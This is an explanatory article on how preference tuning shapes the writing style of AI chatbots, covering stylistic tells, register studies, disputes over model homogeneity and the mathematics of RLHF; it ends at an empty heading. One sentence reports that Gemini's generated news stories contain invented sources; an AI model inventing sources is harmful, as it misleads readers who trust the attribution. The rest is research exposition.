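# The writing style of preference-tuned AI models as a marker that readers may learn to distrust

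## What is preference tuning, and how could a writing style become a marker?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Human judges compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, or an AI system makes the choice for them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's underlying model to produce more answers like the ones chosen. This made language models far more pleasant to use, but it also seems to have given them a recognisable writing style. Over the past few years, readers have shared lists of its supposed signs, such as the word "delve" and the em dash.

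Whether readers will come to distrust that style depends partly on machine learning and partly on communication, in particular on how readers learn to associate a feature of prose with a kind of author.

### From a base model to an assistant

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first trained on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

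A base model continues documents, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an amendment about plant breeders' rights and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. A base model tends to continue a legal letter as a legal letter and a forum quarrel as a forum quarrel, so in that sense it has no single style of its own.

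Supervised instruction tuning keeps the same training procedure but changes the text. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data, and used about 13,000 prompts with contractors' demonstrations of the desired answer. After this stage, the model responds to a question by answering it. Because it was trained on the contractors' own sentences, it may also pick up some of their habits of phrasing.

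Preference tuning asks less of the people involved, because nobody has to write the ideal answer. Somebody only has to choose. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank answers that the model had produced to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. This reward model boils their taste down to a single score. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. (The mathematics of the two methods matters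 for how far they narrow a model's style, but the basic picture needs none of it.)

Instruction tuning trains a model towards one particular text, a token at a time. Preference tuning works on the whole response and also supplies examples of what to avoid, so style can have a large influence. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other, which contains an em dash, sympathises first, then suggests one quick practice run and permission to rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a judge who prefers the warmer reply is mostly choosing a tone. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, but rejects the idea that training after the base model changes only style.

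Contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that these were the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not broader "human values". Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much, which is some evidence that the taste was not peculiar to the original 40. It is weaker evidence about the public, and weaker still about people who have already read a great deal of writing in the same style.

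Developers still use preference tuning, as they did for the models of 2022. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives crowd workers. In the later part of training, developers now combine preference tuning with other methods, above all reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A model labelled "instruction-tuned" has therefore usually been through both supervised training on examples and preference tuning, and often other training as well. Anyone who attributes a habit of style to preference tuning in particular has to rule out these other kinds of training as the cause.

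### Registers and tells

A solicitor chasing unpaid rent writes, "We act for Mr Harris and require payment of the outstanding sum within fourteen days, failing which we shall issue proceedings." Mr Harris, chasing the same rent by text message, writes, "hi, any news on the rent?" Linguists call each of these a register, a variety of language tied to a situation or a kind of speaker. People recognise a register by features that occur together. "Failing which" could appear in a joke between friends, but combined with "we", a long sentence and no contractions, it reads as a legal letter.

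Registers differ in how often linguistic features appear and which ones appear together, so researchers can measure them. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 67 grammatical features to compare human texts with the output of seven instruction-tuned models in five registers, from spoken conversation to news reporting. The models departed from the human pattern in every setup. A model that imitated people perfectly would use as many registers as they do, but many people suspect that tuned models write in the same style whether the task is a cover letter or a condolence note.

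The paragraph below is an invented specimen of that manner. It packs into three sentences what real model output usually spreads more thinly.

> The reopening of the Mill Road library stands as a testament to the power of community. It's not just a building—it's a vibrant hub of learning, connection, and discovery. From its intricate tilework to its lovingly restored reading room, every detail reflects a commitment to preservation, highlighting the rich tapestry of stories that shaped the neighbourhood.

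Most features of this style now have names, largely because WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors, published a guide to spotting machine-written articles. The guide lists "stands as a testament" among stock phrases that inflate a subject's importance, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. It also covers "negative parallelisms", such as "not only this but also that", and the "Rule of Three", as in "learning, connection, and discovery". Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) describes both for readers who want to hide their use of AI. The "it's not X, it's Y" pattern and the em dash are so well known that Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025), an introduction to a magazine essay by Sam Kriss, treats their source as obvious.

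The grammatical habits of AI writing are less well known than its vocabulary. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models use more nominalizations and present participial clauses than people do. Nominalizations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment" and "preservation". A present participial clause is an "-ing" phrase, such as "highlighting the rich tapestry", which here follows the main statement. The paper also cites a finding that two OpenAI models used certain words, including "tapestry" and "intricate", at more than 100 times the human rate.

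Without all this, little remains except that the Mill Road library has reopened with its old tiles and a restored reading room. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, described this lack of substance as a clearer sign of AI writing than any word or punctuation mark.

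A tell is a word, punctuation habit or sentence pattern that is more frequent in model text than in comparable human text, and that readers may take as evidence of machine authorship. The human text must be comparable because what is normal varies by genre. An em dash is unremarkable in a literary essay but odd in a text message, and a tourist brochure could have praised the library in these terms long before chatbots existed. A tell therefore makes machine authorship more likely but doesn't prove it, and it is weaker evidence when the feature is common in comparable human writing. The Wikipedia editors' guide, as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), points out that models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia's, so some text with these features will be human. It adds that some of the signs, especially punctuation, may not apply outside Wikipedia.

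### Cues and signals

Biologists who study communication distinguish between cues and signals, two ways one animal can learn something from another. *The Indexical Voice*, a paper on what the voices of humans and other primates reveal, describes a cue as information given off and a signal as information given. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, defines a signal more technically as an act or structure that affects another organism, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the other organism's response evolved along with it. A cue can also affect another organism, but it did not evolve because of that effect. For example, a predator's height may frighten its prey, but predators did not evolve to be tall for that reason.

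Among people, intention can take the place of evolution. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, offers the carbon dioxide in human breath, which guides a mosquito to its meal although the person breathing would much rather it did not. (Donath calls such unintended indicators "evidence" and uses "cue" for anything from which an observer can infer a hidden quality. The biologists' narrower sense is handier for talking about tells.)

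A tell is a cue in this narrower sense. As far as anyone knows, no developer set out to make "tapestry" a sign of machine writing. If the usual explanation is right, the word is a by-product of training that aimed at something else. A deliberate typo is a signal, because someone who leaves "teh" in an email to make the recipient think a person typed it is trying to change what the recipient believes. The same typo made by accident is a cue. Readers can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so a writer can pass off a deliberate typo as an accident.

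One feature can also be both a signal and a cue. In Donath's example, someone wears a fur coat to display wealth, and a robber takes it as a sign that the wearer has jewellery. Similarly, a job applicant who has a chatbot polish a cover letter intends the smooth prose as a signal of competence, but the recruiter may read it as a cue that the applicant did not write the letter.

Donath argues that once receivers find a signal too unreliable and stop heeding it, senders gain nothing by producing it and eventually give it up. Cues, however, can persist without an audience. People breathe out carbon dioxide even where there are no mosquitoes to detect it. By the same reasoning, readers' distrust will not remove a tell from a model's output unless it leads a developer to change the training or a user to edit the text.

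Cues can also turn into signals. Smit gives the example of a dog baring its teeth, which at first merely preceded a bite. Other animals benefited from noticing it, dogs benefited from being noticed, and baring the teeth became a threat. The small rough spots in human prose could likewise become signals once readers start looking for them. Mahadevan, a self-described "em dash apologist", told the Reuters Institute that every dash now prompts the thought that someone will suspect AI. A writer who removes dashes to avoid that suspicion is using their absence as a signal of human authorship.

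### The chain of claims

The prediction that readers will learn to distrust the style of tuned models strings together several claims:

1. Models from different developers share a style that sets them apart from comparable human writers.
2. Preference tuning is what produces it.
3. Readers recognise it.
4. Readers who recognise it place less trust in the text or its author.
5. Writers change how they write in response.

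Any of these can fail while others hold, so each needs its own test. The shared style might turn out to be several styles. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, compared texts about diabetes from ChatGPT and Gemini and found them about as distinct as the work of different human authors. For example, ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar". The models' styles could still resemble each other, but somebody has to demonstrate the resemblance.

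Readers could recognise and dislike the style of the library paragraph even if it came from brochures in the training data, or from the contractors who wrote the first demonstrations, rather than from preference tuning. But the cause matters to a developer who wants a different voice and needs to know which part of the training to change. It also matters to a reader who wonders whether the style's telltale features will last and needs to know what keeps producing them.

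Readers may catch a caricature like the library paragraph but miss a model that someone has asked to write plainly, and they may accuse a person who simply likes em dashes. Even readers who recognise the style correctly may not mind it. In the Reuters Institute's survey on AI and the news, a third of respondents said they would be comfortable with AI writing the text of an article, compared with 55% for help with spelling. Many people evidently care who does the writing, but discomfort with AI writing in general doesn't necessarily mean they will believe a particular article less, and they may not care at all who wrote the instructions for a dishwasher.

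The response of writers is the least settled of the five, because it can undo the others. If enough people and enough chatbot users remove known tells from their text, the tells stop distinguishing the two groups and chatbot writing gets harder to recognize. The raters who supply the preferences may also react to known tells. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University recruited people to imitate the rating work behind RLHF, and found that they tended to prefer texts containing typical chatbot vocabulary, with exceptions that included "delve" and "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have disliked those words because they had become too well known as signs of chatbot writing. If so, preference tuning could start to reduce the best-known tells while the less familiar ones remain.

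## Do tuned models write alike, and unlike people?

The claim that tuned models share a style of their own depends on both how much their text differs from human text and how similar their outputs are to each other. These two measurements are easy to confuse. If one model writes "rather than" in every paragraph and another writes "furthermore", both differ from ordinary human prose, but they also differ from each other, so a reader who has learned to spot one may miss the other.

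To measure how much models' writing differs from people's, researchers need human texts of the same kind and on the same topics, which are plentiful. To judge whether models are unusually similar to each other, they need many different people's answers to the same request, because people repeat each other too. Few researchers have collected such answers.

### Counting grammar

Much of the research on distance uses a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. A program counts the 67 grammatical features that Nieth and colleagues used, including past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and nominalizations. Biber applied factor analysis, a statistical technique, to texts from 23 registers to find which features rise and fall together. Stories, for example, tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either, so both features count towards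 a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative text.

Biber found six such dimensions, and a text's score on each is a weighted sum of its feature counts. One runs from "involved" text, such as an informal conversation, to "informational" text, such as an encyclopedia entry. Another runs from situation-dependent to explicit reference. A listener has to be in the room to understand "put it over there," but not to understand "put the ladder against the north wall." Dimensions let a researcher report that a model's text is less involved than a person's, which most people will understand more easily than 67 separate percentages.

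The best-known study of this kind is *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which Reinhart and colleagues published in 2025. As *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises it, they gave models 500-word chunks of human text and had them write the next 500 words. This produced two corpora that pair model text with human text of the same genre and subject. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations one and a half to two times as often. The figure of more than 100 times the human rate for "tapestry" and similar words also comes from this study. The grammatical ratios are smaller but probably matter more, because participial clauses are common enough for a doubling to affect almost any page, while a rare word can reach 100 times the human rate and still appear only occasionally.

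Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier on 66 of Biber's features to identify which of seven sources, one human and six models, had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time. Separating people from models perfectly and then guessing among the six models would have scored only about 29% on equal numbers of texts from each source, so the grammar differed between models too. Base versions of Meta's Llama models imitated human text better than the instruction-tuned versions did, which suggests that something in the later stages of training pushes models away from human grammar.

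Models also move grammar in this direction when they edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised essays that people had drafted. Adjectives rose by 57% to 90% and pronouns fell by 40% to 60%. Even when the models were asked to make minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

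### Do models change their style to suit the task?

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar continuation test on 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of contemporary British English and compared its continuations with the human authors' own. The score accounts for the fact that human authors' style also varies within a text. For each of Biber's dimensions, they divided the average gap between model and human continuations by the standard error of the gap between the two parts of the human texts. A large score means that the model's continuations differed from the human ones by much more than a human author's normal variation would explain.

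Most of the models wrote text that was more informational than the human text, more explicit in its reference and less abstract. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent, while the models mostly matched the human text in how narrative it was. This is good evidence for a shared style, because the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, which do not all train their models in the same way.

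The base models again did well in English. The continuations by Llama 3.1 405B Base differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts all had nearly the same scores, whatever the original was like.

Two further results suggest that the shared style may not be a fixed property of a model. Models from the same company usually did not cluster together. And when Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long set of standing instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short instruction. Some of what people call a model's style may therefore come from the assistant described in its instructions. English results may also make the models seem more humanlike than they are in other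 languages. In Czech, the best model was about as far from human text as the worst models were in English.

Nieth and colleagues object that continuation tests are too easy, because the opening 500 words already contain the register the model has to produce. They gave their seven models only a description of the situation, such as a forum where users write short stories from each other's prompts. They measured the distance between the model and human texts as whole collections, using the distance between two random samples of human text as a baseline. The model closest to the human pattern varied by register, and larger models were not reliably closer. A model that writes passable news may therefore write unconvincing conversation, so a single ranking from most to least human would not be very useful.

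All seven of these models missed the human pattern in every register, but a model can do that and still change its style considerably between registers. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much style changes between registers, but only in ChatGPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The researchers collected 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries by people, and had ChatGPT write on the same topics. They counted the 27 most common function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", which reveal more about an author's habits than about the topic.

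The human essays differed clearly from the human encyclopedia entries on the main dimension of variation. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were statistically indistinguishable, and both resembled human encyclopedia entries more than human essays. With a different prompt they did differ, but by less than the human texts did. Within a single register, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as texts by many different people, which Dentella and colleagues had not expected. So ChatGPT's style was narrow mainly in that it changed little from one task to another.

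Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found less variety in newer models than in older ones. They had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines, and used a detailed computer grammar of English to identify every construction. They then calculated the Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i, so the index is high when a writer uses many constructions fairly evenly. Journalists used a wider range of constructions than any model. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used a narrower range than the base models of 2023. The newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and to add modifiers and participial phrases such as "killing all on board".

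Gude and colleagues also counted grammatical classes of words, such as verbs that need two complements. The older base models used a more diverse mix of these classes than the journalists did, and the newer models had lost much of that variety. But besides being tuned, the newer models had different training data, a different prompt and often a different size, so the comparison can't show that tuning caused the loss.

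### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other concerns their ideas more than their grammar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

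In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups on a plot, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

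Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reran the metaphor test on 15 newer models and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original ones. They reject the claim that the answers form two groups, because the plot reduces a very large number of dimensions to two and every clustering method they applied to their new data found more than two clusters. They also had a model label what each answer compared time to. In the original answers, 90% used a river, about 3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many other images. This correction removes the second group but hardly makes the models look original. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

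Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compare 0.8 with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models do repeat ideas more than the shared request explains, but by a factor of two or three, far less than the original comparison suggests.

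Neither team has a human comparison. Most people might well choose the river of time too, since the metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they did not use the supposedly human answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The third dispute is about the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that developers need to address the problem in training, after a sampling method failed to produce enough variety. They reply that nobody has shown that this sampling method increases variety, and that rewording the request does. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many independent directions the answers spread across rose from about 44 to 120. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about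 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Some of this disagreement depends on wording. A more cautious version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, calls the similarity of unrelated answers only a reference for scale, and presents training as one part of a broader approach. The criticisms of the two groups and of the baseline are weaker against that version, but the lack of human answers is still just as serious a problem.

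Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests, so that the topic had no influence. Pairs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.111, and pairs from different models 0.109. This measure barely reflects a shared voice, so the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* are poor evidence for or against a common style. The identical phrases are better evidence, but they are examples and not a measurement.

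### Which words belong to which model?

Graphite, a digital marketing agency, has made the largest recent comparison of wording. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics from nine models. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026), the models wrote from summaries of the originals. Graphite sells services to companies that want to be found through search engines and chatbots, so it benefits from attention to the subject, but it has published its articles and lists of tells for anyone to check.

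Druck defines a tell as any word, short phrase or pattern with gaps that is common enough to measure and that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. Nearly 13,000 tells meet this definition, and 65% of them each belong to only one family of models. The tells of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra include corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply". Those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 include superlatives such as "single most" and the pattern "less like a … and more like", which it used about 105 times as often as people did. Those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro include "furthermore".

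The average strength of 11 well-known tells fell by between 21% and 50% across the three families. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. But Druck still found around 3,700 tells in Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found across the two models were common to both. For example, Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

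The October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) adds Claude Opus 5.5, which used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5. Opus 5 had used them about as often as people. In these articles, an em dash was more likely to come from a person than from either of the two newest models. Yet the number of tells fell by only 4%. The phrase "is genuinely" became much rarer, but "can help you" became eight times as common.

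The next table adds two measures to the counts of tells. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores on both from the same research. Divergence measures how far a model's overall word choice is from that of the human articles, so lower is closer. The mannered-prose score rates, out of 100, how much a text uses metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement. Claude Opus 5 assigned the mannered-prose ratings, so they are subjective and come from a single model.

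| | Tells | Divergence from human word choice | Mannered-prose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3,700 | 0.109 | 7.91 |
| Human articles | – | – | 6.65 |

Astra is the plainest of the three models but also the furthest from people in its choice of words, so which model is "more human" depends on the measure. OpenAI's newer model moved slightly away from human usage (Sol's divergence was 0.101), while Claude moved towards it. Claude's tells have also fallen by about a third since Opus 4, which had 3,746. "New tells replace old ones" is therefore a fair description of the two OpenAI models, but only a partial one of Claude.

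Graphite's method probably exaggerates how different the families are. If Claude uses a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and GPT uses it at 1.9 times, only Claude passes the threshold. The method also counts related phrases separately. The list for Opus 5.5 includes "this matters", "why … matters" and "matters most", which are close to being one habit. Readers may also notice a shared habit in phrases that use different words for the same purpose. Opus 5.5 wrote "rather than simply" 32 times as often as people did, and "is more than a …" followed by "it" 98 times as often. Both set up a contrast, much as Astra's "not simply" does.

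The texts are all web articles written from one fixed prompt, with no request to sound human or avoid tells. The figures therefore describe the default style in one genre, and a model may have quite different tells in a short story or an email.

### Can anyone tell the families apart?

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not all write in one indistinguishable style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates or samples for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from those three companies, including texts from two models released after it.

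The guessing models gave fairly consistent reasons. GPT's texts contain hedges, admissions of gaps in the evidence and frequent aphorisms. Claude's have generous accounts of opposing views, dry wit and quiet endings. Gemini's have many adjectives and clichés, and its news stories contain invented sources. Some of the clues were much smaller, such as curly quotation marks or a missing comma before "and". A small clue can be enough to tell the models apart if it appears consistently, so high accuracy shows that the styles differ consistently, but not that they differ by much.

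A company's style also seems to stay recognisable from one model version to the next, even if most of the individual phrases change, as Graphite found for GPT. The best guesser, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company nearly every time for the big three. It almost never identified the exact version, and got only one right out of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Texts from the other eight companies were harder to identify, and no guesser named the right company for more than 35% of them. The three best guessers named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Desai and colleagues think the likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this. The researchers found Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3's texts far more often than in those of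 earlier Kimi models. Their separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift, even after they removed the information-dense manner that recent models share.

### One register or several styles?

The phrase "one homogenized register" is most accurate for grammar. Instruction-tuned models from different companies tend towards the same noun-heavy, informational and explicit prose. They do this whether they continue a text or edit one, and there is some evidence that they change their style less than people do when the task changes. A legal letter and a friendly note from the same chatbot may both read somewhat like an encyclopedia. However, much of this evidence comes from models that are at least a generation old, and the register studies did not cover the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

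The phrase is misleading about wording. Most of the tells that Graphite counted are each specific to one model family, many disappear in the next version, and another model can usually identify which of the three largest companies produced a text. "Several related and changing styles" describes the wording better, and is probably the better description overall because it also allows for the grammar that the families share. Some families are also related because one was trained on another's output.

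Readers who learned to spot AI writing from "delve" and the em dash, which marked particular models at a particular time, will miss much of what Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra write. Grammatical habits, such as frequent use of participial clauses, seem to last longer, but they are harder to notice because no single participial clause looks suspicious.

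## Why does tuning on preferences change and narrow a model's style?

Base models continue human text in a nearly human style, but their tuned versions mostly do not. During later training, models come to use certain features more often, such as nominalizations and the word "tapestry", and their answers to repeated requests become more alike. Preference tuning could cause both changes, because optimizing for a slight preference among raters can produce a strong habit in the model. But recent research finds that much of the narrowing happens in supervised tuning and some is already present in base models, so preference tuning probably amplifies the style more than it creates it.

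### What the training maximises

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer wants a model that scores well with the reward model without moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model produces a response y, and r(y) the reward model's score for it. The starting point is a fixed reference model, usually the same model after supervised instruction tuning, with probabilities π_ref(y). Training tries to maximise

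E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without the penalty, a model could maximize its average score by giving the highest-scoring response every time.

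Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the optimum as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If π\* is the right-hand side scaled to sum to one, the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π\*, so it is highest when π equals π\*. Under π\*, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Because β divides the reward, small differences in reward have a large effect when β is small. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

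### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply this to a choice between two answers, y and y′. Reward models usually assume that the odds of a rater picking one answer over another depend only on the difference in reward. If a proportion p of raters prefer y, then

p / (1 − p) = exp(r(y) − r(y′))

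Dividing the optimal probability of y by that of y′ removes the scaling constant and leaves

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Tuning multiplies the model's original odds of preferring one answer to another by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a model that started with no preference would end up with the same odds as the raters. But Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the raters' odds are raised to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, their odds are four to one, and with β at 0.1 the same model would end up favoring that answer by about a million to one.

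Preferences about wording are probably much weaker than that. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), people chose between pairs of research abstracts and picked the version with more "AI words" 52.4% of the time. The table shows the formula's result for that figure, first for a reference model that is equally likely to produce either version, then for one that produces the preferred version only 1% of the time.

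| β | Power | Final share, starting from 50% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and do not describe any deployed model. The raters compared whole abstracts, which differed in more than one word. Real training also stops short of the optimum, relies on an imperfect reward model and involves far more than two possible responses. The last column shows how much the result depends on the reference model, since at β = 0.1 a version that was rare before tuning stays rare.

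Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same process removes harmless variation between synonyms. If 51% of raters prefer one of two equally likely synonyms and β is 0.01, the model ends up using it 98% of the time, though at exactly 50% the formula changes nothing. They also asked a model they had tuned with DPO for a story about a doctor and a close relative, and the two stories printed in their paper are both about a Dr Amelia and her ailing father.

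One proposed cause is the divergence penalty, even though it is also what preserves any variety in the responses. Its weight, β, controls both how close the model stays to the reference model and how varied its responses are, so a developer who lowers β to give the reward more influence also loses variety. Some of this narrowing is useful. When raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, the developer wants the model to follow the majority nearly every time. That reasoning works for a question of fact, but it is much less convincing for a choice like the name of a fictional doctor.

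The formula's general direction holds in practice. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday cultural choices, such as individualism over collectivism. More training steps or a weaker penalty made the favoured side more dominant. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.) The effect spread to topics outside the training data and from multiple-choice questions to free writing. However, these preferences were about values, and a preference for the word "nuanced" may not spread the same way.

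### Do raters prefer "AI words"?

In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward tried to rule out simpler explanations. The 21 overused words they studied were far more common in ChatGPT's writing than in research abstracts, news, Wikipedia or any of several regional varieties of English, so training data alone probably doesn't explain the overuse. They found no support for the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian raters. Their first experiment on raters' preferences was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

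For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The tuned version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base version, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. A few words made the list because of the choice of abstracts, such as "radar", which was the subject of several.

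This comparison can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised tuning, since the tuned Llama had been through both. Juzek and Ward designed their experiment with raters to address this. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how heavily it used the words on their list. They discarded versions containing the best-known AI words, then chose the 30 pairs of similar length with the widest gaps in score. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, most for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

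The preference of 52.4% to 47.6% passed a standard significance test, but that test assumes every rating is independent, and each person judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, also gave 52.4%. Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, but their test compares it with zero when it should be compared with 50%. Their numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 49% to 55%. At β = 0.1, the formula converts that range into one from 43% to 90%. The preference may well be real, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than Juzek and Ward suggest.

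The average also combines different results, which Juzek and Ward noticed only afterwards. Raters chose the wordier version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. If raters do like such words, nobody knows why. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that young raters may prefer words that were already becoming more common.

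### A preference for the familiar

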